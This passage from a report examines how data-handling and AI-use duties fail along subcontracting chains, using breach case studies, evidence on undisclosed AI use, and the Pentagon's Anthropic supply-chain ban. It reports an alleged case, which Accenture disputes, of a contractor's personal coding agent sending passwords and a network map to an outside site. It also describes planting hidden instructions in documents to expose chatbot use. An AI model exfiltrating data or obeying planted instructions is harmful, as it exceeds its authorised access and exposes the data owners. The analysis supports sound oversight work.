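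Someone working for a government agency in New South Wales put flood victims' details into ChatGPT, and that use of AI was itself the violation. WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor connected a personal AI agent to a Pentagon system. If so, the AI use would again be the violation, but Accenture rejects that account.

For each breach, this section describes what the written data-handling duty was, at which tier it failed, who learned of the failure and when, and what effect the contract had afterwards.

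### Sixty days between Okta and its customers

Okta's software handles logins for other companies' employees. In early 2022 some of its support staff worked for Sitel, a call-centre company that had bought Okta's original supplier, Sykes, the year before. Okta was the prime contractor and Sitel was the tier-one subcontractor. Sitel's engineers could trigger password resets for the employees of Okta's customers, though they couldn't choose the new passwords.

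Okta's customers had good protection on paper. Okta's *Data Processing Addendum* (2020), a template that Okta had signed in advance, made it liable for its sub-processors' work as if it had done the work itself, unless the main agreement provided otherwise. Customers could ask for a list of sub-processors and had ten business days to object to a new one. Okta also promised to tell a customer "without undue delay after becoming aware" of unauthorised access to the customer's data, including data that a sub-processor held. This duty began only when Okta became aware, even if Sitel already knew.

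Okta (2022) published a timeline soon after the breach became public. The table combines this timeline with an account from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and Okta customer.

| Date in 2022 (UTC) | What happened | Calendar days after Okta sent Sitel its evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 23:18 | Okta gets an alert about an attempt to take over a Sitel engineer's account | |
| January 21, 00:28 | Okta suspends the account | |
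| January 21, 18:00 | Okta sends Sitel its technical evidence | 0 |
| February 28 | Sitel's forensic firm finishes investigating | 38 |
| March 10 | The firm dates its report to Sitel | 48 |
| March 17 | Sitel sends Okta a summary | 55 |
| March 22, 03:22 | A tweet suggests that hackers have breached Okta | 60 |
| March 22, 03:30 | A Cloudflare employee forwards the tweet to Cloudflare's security team | 60 |
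| March 22, 12:27 | Sitel sends Okta the full report | 60 |

Subcontractors normally report incidents to the company that hired them, but according to Okta, it was the one that first warned its subcontractor, Sitel. Okta suspended the affected user account within 70 minutes and sent Sitel the evidence in under 19 hours, then waited eight weeks for a summary.

Sitel disputed this account. In The Record's *Sitel blames Okta breach on ‘legacy’ network from acquisition*, the company says it contacted possibly affected clients on January 21 and stayed in regular contact with them afterwards. It traced the breach to the network it had acquired with Sykes. Sitel Group (2022) declined to comment on its work for any particular brand.

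Both accounts could be true. A supplier can announce an incident on the first day without explaining that hackers had controlled a computer while it was logged in to the client's systems, which was what Okta needed to know. A 72-hour deadline wouldn't have helped much if Sitel could meet it with so little information. A better clause would also set a deadline for reporting which systems, accounts and clients were affected.

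Okta itself caused the last five days of the delay. It had Sitel's summary on March 17 but began notifying customers only on March 22, after the hacking group Lapsus$ had posted screenshots from the engineer's computer. The summary hadn't included the screenshots, but Okta admitted that it should have moved faster. In its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022), Okta also accepted that it was "ultimately responsible" for Sitel and should have forced more information out of it.

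It is less clear that Okta broke its written promise. In January it knew it had blocked an attempt on one account. If it became aware of the wider access only on March 17 or March 22, the addendum gave customers no claim for the weeks before. A customer can avoid this by having the notice period start when the sub-processor finds out, which gives the prime contractor a reason to press its supplier for prompt reports.

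Poor information also made the breach look bigger. Okta first told 366 customers, about 2.5% of the total, that the breach might have affected them, because it had counted every customer whose account any Sitel employee had opened during the five days when hackers had access to Sitel. In its final report on the investigation in April, Okta (2022) said the hackers had controlled one computer for 25 minutes, opened two customers' accounts and failed to reset any passwords. The other 364 customers had spent weeks dealing with a breach that hadn't affected them.

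Okta ended its relationship with Sitel within days. It also decided to manage all outside support workers' devices itself, so that it wouldn't have to rely on a third party for the facts in a future incident. It promised stricter audits of its sub-processors, but managing the devices was probably more useful because Okta could then inspect them directly.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed shareholders' claims about the Okta breach in *In re Okta, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023), but allowed them to amend the claims. The shareholders alleged that Okta hadn't required sub-processors to follow its own security rules, but the judge noted that neither of the former employees they relied on had said so. The shareholders also hadn't shown that Okta's executives knew of the January incident by March 7, when the company filed its annual report. They couldn't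 establish at that stage what Okta had demanded of Sitel, even with lawyers and former employees as witnesses.

Okta settled the shareholders' lawsuit in 2024 for $60 million. *In re Okta, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a page by the shareholders' law firm, Labaton Keller Sucharow, lists late disclosure of the breach among the allegations. Bloomberg Law's *Okta Settles Securities Suit Over Merger Fallout for $60 Million* (2024) describes the case as being about a badly handled merger, which fits the claims that had survived in 2023. Either way, the money went to people who had bought Okta's shares. A customer claiming under the addendum would have faced the liability limit in its main agreement.

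### When the victims are a customer's customers

In late May 2023 the criminal group Clop exploited a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer program made by Progress Software. PBI, which audits records and traces addresses for insurers and pension funds, was one of the many companies that ran the program.

In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2023), PBI told victims that it worked for "your insurer or for a company acting on your insurer's behalf". The wording had to cover both people whose insurers hired PBI directly and people whose insurers used it through another company. Many of them had probably never heard of PBI.

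Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, counted at least 63 organisations affected by the attack on PBI. Nine of these exposed the records of hundreds of further organisations, more than 200 of them through Milliman, an actuarial firm. A pension plan in this last group relied on Milliman, which relied on PBI, which relied on Progress. The plan could have vetted Milliman carefully and still not known that its members' Social Security numbers were on a MOVEit server.

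The contracts in these chains are mostly private, so it is harder to establish what each company had promised than it is for Okta. Even if every company had copied a strict security clause into its contract with the next, the hackers would still have got in, because the software had a flaw that nobody had fixed. A duty to delete each file after processing it might have done more good, because the thieves could take only the files that were on the server.

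Notice between companies worked fairly well. According to PLANSPONSOR's *MOVEit Data Breach Hits Fidelity via Vendor PBI*, PBI discovered the breach on June 2 and wrote to potentially affected customers on or around June 4, which would satisfy a 72-hour clause. The article puts the number of people affected in retirement plans run by Fidelity at 371,359.

The people whose records Clop had stolen waited much longer to be notified. One filing with the Office of the Maine Attorney General, covering 336,672 people, dates the letters August 25, 84 days after PBI's discovery. Another filing there gives August 10. The delay wasn't necessarily illegal, because Maine's 30-day limit starts only when a company has determined the scope of a breach. That can take a while when the files belong to clients of clients and each name has to be matched with the organisation that must notify that person. Cybersecurity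 Dive reported that Clop had boasted of the thefts on June 6 and given its victims until June 14 to start negotiating.

The August 10 filing's account of the attack comes from PBI's own investigation. PBI's client had to tell a regulator and the public what had happened on a server it had no access to, so it passed on PBI's account.

*Progress Software Corporation, PBI Research Services Hit with Class Action* describes a proposed class action that victims filed against both companies on June 28, before the August letters went out. People in pension plans normally have no contract with either company. The privity rule therefore stops them from enforcing the promises PBI made to its clients, but it doesn't necessarily stop a negligence claim.

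CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, also had data stolen through PBI. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, the data included Social Security numbers, dates of birth and the names of family members. Some of the people at risk therefore weren't members of any plan, and were one step further from the contracts than the members.

### AI companies as the way in

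Drift talks to visitors on a company's website and passes promising sales leads to the company's staff. To do this, it connects to the company's account at Salesforce, where many businesses keep records about their customers. For each connection, Drift holds an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one program access an account on another without a password.

Hackers stole these tokens. The Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the hackers used them from August 8 to at least August 18, 2025 to copy large amounts of data out of Salesforce accounts. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. The hackers searched the data for passwords and access keys to other systems. According to The Stack, they also got into email in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts.

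The companies had given an outside vendor standing access to a database of other people's information, and attackers stole the vendor's credentials. Any sales tool with the same access could have led to the same damage, without an AI model misbehaving. A ban on training with customer data would have made no difference, and neither would a duty to disclose AI, because the companies had installed Drift themselves.

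For the customers of those 700 organisations, Drift was a supplier's supplier. If the consulting firm in the benefits study had put Drift on its website and kept its correspondence with the agency in Salesforce, the thieves could have read the agency's emails about the study. If the agency had asked which AI the firm used to perform the contract, the firm could truthfully have left Drift out, since a marketing chatbot has nothing to do with interviewing claimants. A data-handling duty covering every system with access to the customer's data would still have included Drift.

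Salesloft's first warning was too narrow. According to CPO Magazine, the company initially believed that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected, but Google later advised everyone with any Drift connection to assume that hackers had the token. A customer that had linked Drift only to its email would have concluded from Salesloft's first notice that it was safe.

Technical measures stopped the theft. According to Wiz, a cloud security company, Google revoked the affected tokens and switched off Drift's connection to Workspace, while Salesforce and Salesloft revoked theirs and removed Drift from Salesforce's app store. These steps protected even companies that hadn't read the warnings. A shared platform can cut off a compromised vendor for all its customers at once, whereas a flow-down clause has to work separately in every contract. But the platforms couldn't recover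 the data, and Google referred questions about the effects to Salesloft or its customers. Clients of an affected company still depended on that company for information.

Mercor's position in the chain is unusual because its customers are the model developers. It recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data for clients including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). In this case the developers had the secrets to protect, and they presumably had the bargaining power to get strong confidentiality clauses.

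The weak point was further down the chain, in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications with AI services. Hackers put malicious code into it in March 2026. The security news site teiss reported that Mercor had confirmed it was one of thousands of organisations affected, and that a group called TeamPCP had been blamed for the LiteLLM attack. Lapsus$, the name behind the Okta screenshots, claimed responsibility for the theft from Mercor.

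The extent of the loss is less certain than the link to LiteLLM. Nolan reported that Mercor confirmed an incident that may have exposed company and user data. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, treats the exposure of customer data and training information as established. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) does the same for the developers' training methods. Mercor's more cautious version seems safer to rely on, because a criminal group trying to sell or ransom what it had would have reason to exaggerate, though Mercor also had good reason to play the loss down.

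If Mercor had promised to answer for its software components, its customers would have had someone to claim against, but the promise wouldn't have kept the malicious code out.

Customers with an up-to-date SBOM from Mercor could have searched it for LiteLLM on the day the news broke and asked Mercor about the library before the company had finished investigating. But an SBOM that omitted the library's version wouldn't have shown whether Mercor had the poisoned release.

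Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to a WIRED report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The Next Web adds that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations and that a class action covers more than 40,000 people. Pausing work is the fastest remedy for a customer because it requires no court or proof of fault. The Pentagon, by contrast, soon took delivery of its F-35s despite the Chinese magnet alloy, because it needed the jets. A pause doesn't recover the data, but it does pressure the supplier to answer questions, which Okta neglected to do with Sitel.

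### When using the AI was the violation

The New South Wales Reconstruction Authority runs a programme that offers to buy, rebuild or raise homes at risk of flooding in the north of the state. Between March 12 and 15, 2025, someone working for the authority uploaded a spreadsheet of applicants to ChatGPT, which the authority had not approved. teiss' *Data breach exposes personal details of over 2,000* reports that the spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows and included names, addresses, contact details and dates of birth, and that the upload broke internal security rules.

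The violation was complete once the spreadsheet left the authority's control, even though no hacker was involved and OpenAI may have kept the data secure. Of the published cases, this one is the closest to the freelancer's in the benefits study.

NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach* first described the person as a "former contractor". A later version, *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, has "former temporary staff member". The label affects which document held the duty, because a contractor's obligations come from a contract and a temporary employee's come mostly from workplace rules, but it made little difference to the outcome. The duty had at most one contract to pass through, so the losses that build up over three or four tiers can't explain the failure. Even with a perfect flow-down, the person with the spreadsheet can still break the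 rule.

The public found out on October 6, nearly seven months after the upload. That period includes the time the authority took to discover the upload and investigate it. The announcement came on a public holiday, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*. The first estimate was up to 3,000 people, and the final count was 2,031.

The authority apologised, told people whether the upload included their information, and offered them support. GovTech Review's *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach* (2025) adds that the state's cyber security agency would keep monitoring the internet and the dark web for the data, and that there was no evidence that any of it had become public. Such monitoring suits a theft, after which someone may try to sell the data, but it can't show whether the rows are still on OpenAI's servers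 or whether anyone used them for training. If the person who uploaded the data had used a personal account, the authority would have had no contract under which to demand an answer.

The duty to give notice was therefore the only one that worked, and the notice came late. The applicants could at least watch for fraud, but it isn't clear what else they could do, because a date of birth, unlike a password, can't be changed.

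The most recent case is more serious if it is true. In late October 2026, WIRED reported, citing its sources, that an Accenture contractor had wanted to automate some coding on a secure Defense Department system. According to Cyberpresso's retelling, *An Accenture Contractor Reportedly Let a Personal Claude Agent Loose*, the contractor linked the system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gave the agent their login details. The agent ran for two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified information, to an outside website. *It’s 100 percent a national security threat* (Collins, 2026) calls the website high-risk. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) notes that intelligence agencies use the system.

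Accenture says an investigation found the allegations without merit. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, so the case can illustrate a risk but isn't an established breach.

If the sources are right, the Pentagon's rules for users of its systems would apply, and possibly clause 7012 as well, if covered defence information reached the personal account. The chain would have run from the Pentagon to Accenture, to one person, to Anthropic, and on to a website that no one had chosen as a supplier. An agent adds that last step. In New South Wales, a person decided to send one spreadsheet to one company, whereas an agent with a person's login can keep sending data to new places for weeks, and each request would look as if it came from the authorised user.

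A clause aimed at AI vendors would have done little in either of these cases, because the vendor had promised the customer nothing. Terms about staff and their tools would have done just as little for the companies that lost data through Drift or LiteLLM. A customer worried about both problems needs two sets of terms, and security requirements for AI vendors are easier to check than terms about staff.

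### The chains that held

These breaches became public because Lapsus$ posted screenshots, Clop boasted on its website, Google's researchers published a warning, and sources spoke to WIRED. A statute requires the Maine filings. Nobody has a reason to write about a chain in which every company obeyed the training ban and deleted the recordings on time.

Okta's breach nearly stayed private. By January 21, Okta had suspended the account, passed the matter to Sitel, and decided that customers didn't need to know. If Lapsus$ hadn't published its screenshots, Okta might have read Sitel's report in March and again decided not to tell customers, perhaps reasonably, since the hackers had achieved so little. Other suppliers must have closed similar incidents without telling anyone.

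Published cases can't show how often data-handling duties are broken, because the share of failures that becomes public is unknown. Suppose 10,000 subcontracting chains contain the same ban on using data to train AI. If 1% of them break it and one in ten of those failures becomes public, there will be ten published cases. There will also be ten if 20% break it and only one failure in 200 becomes public.

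Violations through AI use are probably more hidden than thefts. A thief may want publicity to collect a ransom, whereas an employee who pasted a spreadsheet into a chatbot has good reason to keep quiet. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reported a 93% increase in employees' attempts to upload sensitive data to AI tools. Software may have blocked some of these attempts, and only companies that monitor their staff can supply such counts. Still, there must be far more such uploads than the handful that reach the news.

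The selection of cases also favours breaches involving personal data. Breach-notice laws mostly cover people's records, so a company that leaks them has to notify thousands of people, some of whom will contact journalists. If the transcription vendor in the benefits study used an undisclosed model and then deleted every recording, it would have broken the agency's disclosure duty without triggering any of those laws. None of the six cases is of that kind, but that is very little evidence of how common such breaches are.

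The cases are useful mainly as evidence of how duties fail and what suppliers can do. PBI told its customers within about two days, so a supplier can give prompt notice even during a large attack. Okta waited eight weeks despite being a security company with a well-drafted contract, so a customer with less expertise could easily face the same delay.

The table sets out the answers. Where the contracts are private, the duty on paper is an inference from the kind of business involved.

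| Case | Duty on paper | Where it failed | Who learned, and when | What the contract achieved afterwards | Which duty or measure worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta and Sitel, 2022 (no AI) | Okta answers for sub-processors and gives notice "without undue delay" | Security at tier one; then notice from Sitel to Okta and from Okta to customers | Okta suspected an attempted takeover at once; customers learned 60 days later, some from a tweet | Okta dropped Sitel and took control of support workers' devices; customers' claims faced a liability limit | Okta's own detection |
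| PBI and MOVEit, 2023 (no AI) | Probably security and notice terms in private contracts; state breach-notice laws | A flaw in Progress's software, on PBI's server | PBI's customers after about two days; some individuals after 69 or 84 days | No visible remedy for individuals, who sued PBI and Progress | Notice from PBI to its customers |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 (AI vendor as weak link) | Probably security terms in Salesloft's customer contracts | The AI vendor, which lost its access tokens | Google published a warning before the end of August; Salesloft's first assessment was too narrow | Little that is visible | Google, Salesforce and Salesloft revoking the tokens |
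| Mercor and LiteLLM, 2026 (AI vendor as weak link) | Probably confidentiality terms with model developers | An open-source component below Mercor | Mercor had confirmed the breach by early April, after the March attack on LiteLLM | Meta paused its work with Mercor | The customer's freedom to stop work |
| New South Wales, 2025 (AI use as the violation) | Internal security rules; the authority hadn't approved the tool | One person with access to a spreadsheet | The public in October, nearly seven months after the upload | No visible way to make OpenAI delete the data | Notice to the people affected, late |
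| Accenture, 2026 (AI use as the alleged violation) | Pentagon access rules, and possibly clause 7012 | Allegedly one person at the prime contractor | The public in October, through WIRED's sources | Accenture says an investigation found no merit in the claims | Unclear while Accenture disputes the facts |

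## Would anyone find out if a subcontractor used AI and said nothing?

In 2025 a university researcher recognised that some sources in a consultants' report were fake, which is how the Australian government department that hired them learned they had used AI. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired Deloitte in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The report was published on July 4, 2025, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, then found more than a dozen invented points attributed to his colleagues, Accounting Times reported.

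*Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) lists three nonexistent academic references and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment among the report's errors. A corrected version appeared on the department's website on October 3, the Friday before a long weekend and 91 days after the original was published. According to Fortune (2025), it disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models. Deloitte paid back a little over A$97,000, CFO Dive reported, or about 22% of the price.

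The department had accepted and published the 237-page report without noticing the problem. Rudge noticed because the report was public, the false claims were about real people, and he knew their work. Those conditions seldom hold further down a chain. In the benefits study, the freelancer's summary goes only to the analytics company. If the chatbot added a theme that no claimant had mentioned, the summary would contain no footnote for an outsider to check.

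Rudge's discovery also depended on the AI citing works that don't exist. Newer models that look up their sources probably invent fewer of them, so invented citations should expose less AI use over time.

### Why silence pays

A supplier that admits using AI usually loses trust at once. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which participants judged professors, analysts, creatives and investment funds, among others, and trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who didn't. This happened whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a clause that requires disclosure doesn't prevent the loss of trust.

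Jin Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss in pay. In their experiments, participants paid workers less for using AI, even when the quality of the work was the same. One experiment involved real gig workers and real money.

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use, so a supplier that says nothing is taking a risk. Suppose the freelancer expects to earn $2,000 from the analytics company's next job. Disclosing the chatbot use would cut that fee by $300, and getting caught hiding it would lose them the job. Staying silent then earns more on average as long as the chance of getting caught is below 15%. That chance is probably much lower when the freelancer pastes notes into a personal account at home.

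The analytics company could threaten a bigger penalty, but if it catches only one case in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed $30,000 to outweigh a $300 saving. It would be cheaper to ensure freelancers lose nothing by disclosing AI use, for example by promising the full fee to anyone who declares an approved tool. That wouldn't help with a customer who wants no AI at all.

Hiding AI use is common even among employees, who have more job security than freelancers. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own work. Many of them may have had no duty to disclose it, so the figure doesn't measure how often people break disclosure rules. But it suggests that a manager who says in good faith "we don't use AI" may know only what staff have told them.

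### Workers who were asked not to

The best measurements at the lowest tier come from crowd work, in which people do small online tasks for pay. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) reports figures from 2023 that put AI use at 33–46% of workers on text-summarising tasks. In a series of surveys with 250 participants, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) found rates of AI use from under 10% on the platform Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

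Xu and Malkin also tried asking participants not to use AI and disabling copy and paste, which reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the answers. The study had so few participants that the exact percentages could easily shift, but the gap between the platforms is too large to be due to chance. A customer may gain more from choosing where its supplier recruits than from adding a sentence to the instructions asking participants not to use AI.

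These figures also count only the AI use that the researchers recognised. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and only 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience. Experienced researchers have run more studies, so they have had more chances to see such answers, but some of the newer ones have probably missed them.

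Most of the 44 had relied on their own reading to spot AI use. About 64% mentioned an AI-like style, 43% mentioned answers that were too fluent or generic, and 32% mentioned answers that were suspiciously similar across workers. Nine had learned of it from the workers themselves. An analytics company with one freelancer has no second summary to compare, and the freelancer can remove the obvious signs in a few minutes of editing. Seventeen rejected the work and seventeen blocked the worker, which gives other workers a reason to edit more carefully.

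Better-paid professionals also break rules on AI use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) covers reviewers for ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, who worked under assigned policies on AI use. Of the 1,311 reviewers who answered a question about whether they had used a language model, 662 (50.5%) said they had, and prohibited or borderline uses were common. Reviewers who admitted to such uses often blamed their workload, time pressure or uncertainty about what help was acceptable.

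The freelancer who was behind schedule would recognise the conference reviewers' reasons, though reviewers aren't subcontractors. Doubt about the rules may be the easiest of these to fix. A freelancer who reads "no AI" may not know whether it covers a spelling checker or the automatic summary in a note-taking app, and will probably choose the more convenient reading. A list of permitted and forbidden tools would at least prevent honest mistakes.

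### What each check can see

Text detectors estimate whether a model wrote a passage. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025) found that three commercial detectors outperformed an open-source one. One of the three, Pangram, caught nearly all the AI text while wrongly flagging no more than one in 200 human texts. Developers have released many new models since then, so these error rates may not hold today.

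Even a low false-alarm rate can make a detector's flags unreliable. If the analytics company receives 400 interview summaries, 20 of them written by a chatbot, its detector might catch 19 of those. If it also wrongly flags one human-written summary in 200, that adds about two false flags, and about 90% of all flags will be right. If it wrongly flags one in 20, that adds 19 false flags, and half of all flags will be wrong. The company could still learn something if most of the flags fell on one person's summaries.

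AI detectors are nearly useless for the transcripts, because a transcript consists of the claimants' own words and should look human whether a person or software typed it. Turnaround time is better evidence, since a typist needs several hours for each hour of audio. A vendor that returns 300 hours of interviews the next morning almost certainly didn't use typists.

AI-written code is harder for detectors to identify than AI-written prose because programmers follow shared conventions and much human code looks alike. Some coding agents list themselves as co-author in the project's history, which is a good clue, but users can turn this setting off.

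A customer can also set traps. Xu and Malkin recommend writing some questions and instructions for the AI to read. The analytics company could hide a line in the interview notes asking for an unusual word in the summary. A person would skip that line, but a chatbot might follow it. This works best on someone who pastes text without reading it. It is probably becoming less effective each year, as developers train models to ignore instructions hidden in documents.

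Audit rights let a customer inspect a supplier's records, which makes them good for finding services the supplier paid for. If a transcription vendor sends recordings to a model developer, for example, an auditor could find the developer's name sooner in six months of invoices than in the vendor's security policy. But each contract down the chain has to include audit rights, and click-through terms rarely do. Business records may also miss a freelancer's use of a chatbot, which may be free or charged to a personal card.

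The AI developer's logs could settle most disputes, because they normally show which account sent a request and when. The account holder can usually obtain some of these records, so the agency could require the vendor to export its usage history and pass it up the chain. The freelancer could also export and share their chat history, but would first have to admit that it exists.

In some installations, even the AI's developer may be unable to see how it is used. Anthropic provides a version of Claude for national security work that runs on systems outside its control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic can't view the Defense Department's prompts. Nor can it see the risk scores that a monitoring feature in that version gives each prompt. The logs belong to whoever runs the model, which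 protects confidentiality but makes it harder for outsiders to check how people use it.

The strongest check is to keep the work inside an environment the customer controls, such as a locked-down remote desktop, because the interviews can't easily leave it. Xu and Malkin also suggest recording keystrokes. People who compose a summary pause, delete and go back, whereas pasted text arrives all at once. Somebody copying a chatbot's answer from a phone would type steadily with few corrections, which is unusual but only weak evidence of AI use.

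None of Xu and Malkin's participants used an AI agent that operates the browser itself, but such agents exist, and one could fill in a form without pasting anything. Recording every keystroke is also intrusive, and some countries' privacy rules restrict it. The remote desktop alone is probably enough for one freelancer with sensitive notes. The agency has little hope of getting an eight-person vendor with hundreds of clients to accept either the remote desktop or keystroke recording.

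### The Pentagon's search for Claude

The largest attempt to trace one company's AI through a supplier base began in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

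The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military operations. After the US raid on Venezuela in January, Anthropic had asked Palantir whether the operation used Claude, a question Anthropic called routine. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said he feared the software might refuse a task in the next fight and put troops at risk.

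Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" on February 27, a label that no American company had received before. He told everyone who did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The department later narrowed the ban to work on defense contracts.

The department used two statutes, a statute on national security systems and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The government had issued only one earlier order under the second, against the Swiss cybersecurity firm Acronis, according to Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Challenges DoW’s Supply Chain Risk Designation*. An order under this act triggers a contract clause that applies at every tier. Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that a contractor must report any use of the banned product within three business days and report its plan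 to correct the problem within ten.

The instruction took months to reach some contractors. The table combines the Pentagon memos with the Air Force dates in Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth announces the ban | August 27 |
| March 6 | The department's chief information officer sends a first memo | September 2 |
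| April 2 | A second, almost identical memo restarts the 180 days | September 29 |
| May 21 | The Air Force issues its own order | |
| July 9 | The Air Force Research Laboratory formally notifies its contractors | September 1, after a report by August 1 |

The April instruction took 49 days to get through Air Force headquarters and another 49 to reach the laboratory's contractors, by which time most of the 180 days had passed. Some contractors had heard about the ban earlier, but one that first learned of it from the July notice had 23 days to search its systems, question its own suppliers and report.

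### What contractors had to sign

The first memo gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, which then had to certify full compliance by the final deadline (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). The department had no standard certificate. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) found that offices, sometimes within one agency, sent out forms with different scopes and deadlines. Some forms had a simple box to tick, and the firm had seen wording so poor that a contractor could arguably tick either answer.

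Prime contractors often used long questionnaires to ask subcontractors whether they used Anthropic's products, whether anything they delivered depended on those products, and whether any vendor below them used the products in the work. Some also asked about future plans and how long removal would take. Many questionnaires ended with a reference to the federal law against false statements, which made a careless answer risky.

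Several primes wrote their own certificates instead of passing on the government's wording. One type required a subcontractor either to certify that a comprehensive audit of its own systems and its vendors had found no Anthropic products, or to admit using them and attach a plan to remove them by a fixed date. AI clauses tend to get narrower as they pass down a chain, but some of these requests were broader than the government's. A prime that has to certify for everyone below it has good reason to ask for more than the government did.

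Few small companies could honestly sign the first option. If the benefits study had been a defence contract, the analytics company would have had to audit its transcription vendor to sign it, and that vendor sells on click-through terms and has no duty to give it access. Mayer Brown advised contractors to describe exactly what they had reviewed and certify only what they had verified. That is sound advice for the company signing, but the prime then learns only that its subcontractor found no Claude where it looked.

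### How they searched

The Air Force Research Laboratory collected contractors' answers through an online form, so its results depended on how well each company knew its own software. Many companies build their products on other companies' products, and a National Law Review article pointed out that some contractors may use Claude through a cloud service or business application without realising it. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer whom Alper interviewed, said it would be really hard for most vendors to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. Even open-source code that Anthropic had written could be a problem.

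Labrynth, which makes software for permits and compliance, moved its products from Claude to Google's Gemini after the President ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic. It kept using Claude internally for coding and design, according to Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban's fallout* (2026). A customer could inspect the finished product and find no connection to Claude, although Claude may have written much of the code.

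Agencies moved much faster inside their own networks. Within days of the announcement, the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks and the Office of Personnel Management cut off access. The State Department told staff in an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub". When a court temporarily blocked part of the ban, GSA reversed its own removal just as quickly. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that GSA was offering Anthropic's models again by April 3.

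An agency's firewall can block employees from opening Claude's website, but it can't stop a vendor from sending the agency's data to Claude from the vendor's own servers, because that traffic never crosses the agency's network. The government therefore had to ask vendors about any use outside its own systems.

The Pentagon seems to have removed Claude from its own work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department expected to finish the move within weeks. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. There seems to be no public count of contractors that reported using Claude, and no way to know how many failed to find it.

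The Pentagon was asking under nearly ideal conditions, because its question concerned one named company, a statute backed it, and its suppliers badly wanted its business. An agency that asks about AI in general has to define the term before anyone can start looking.

### How the courts ruled

Courts have ruled both ways on the designation. In August, federal judge Rita Lin in California found the order on national security systems unlawful because the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no proper chance to respond. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the statute gave the Pentagon no power to make contractors with unrelated work stop dealing with Anthropic. The regulation under that statute exempts equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to a contract, much as the OMB memo exempts incidental AI.

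On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the order under the supply chain act. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

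The order that requires reporting at every tier is therefore the one still in force. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, objects that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors more uncertain. The government has acknowledged that contractors may still use Claude for other customers. That is fairer to them, but it makes compliance harder to check, because an engineer may be allowed to use Claude for a civilian client but not for a defence contract on the same laptop.

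### Rules made by contract

Drawing a broader lesson from the dispute, Tillipman (2026) argued in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that agreements between the government and individual vendors increasingly set the rules for military AI, but bind only the companies that signed them. If one side breaks a term, the remedy usually comes months or years later, so enforcement depends mainly on the technical controls a vendor can keep in place once its model is running inside a government system or another company's platform.

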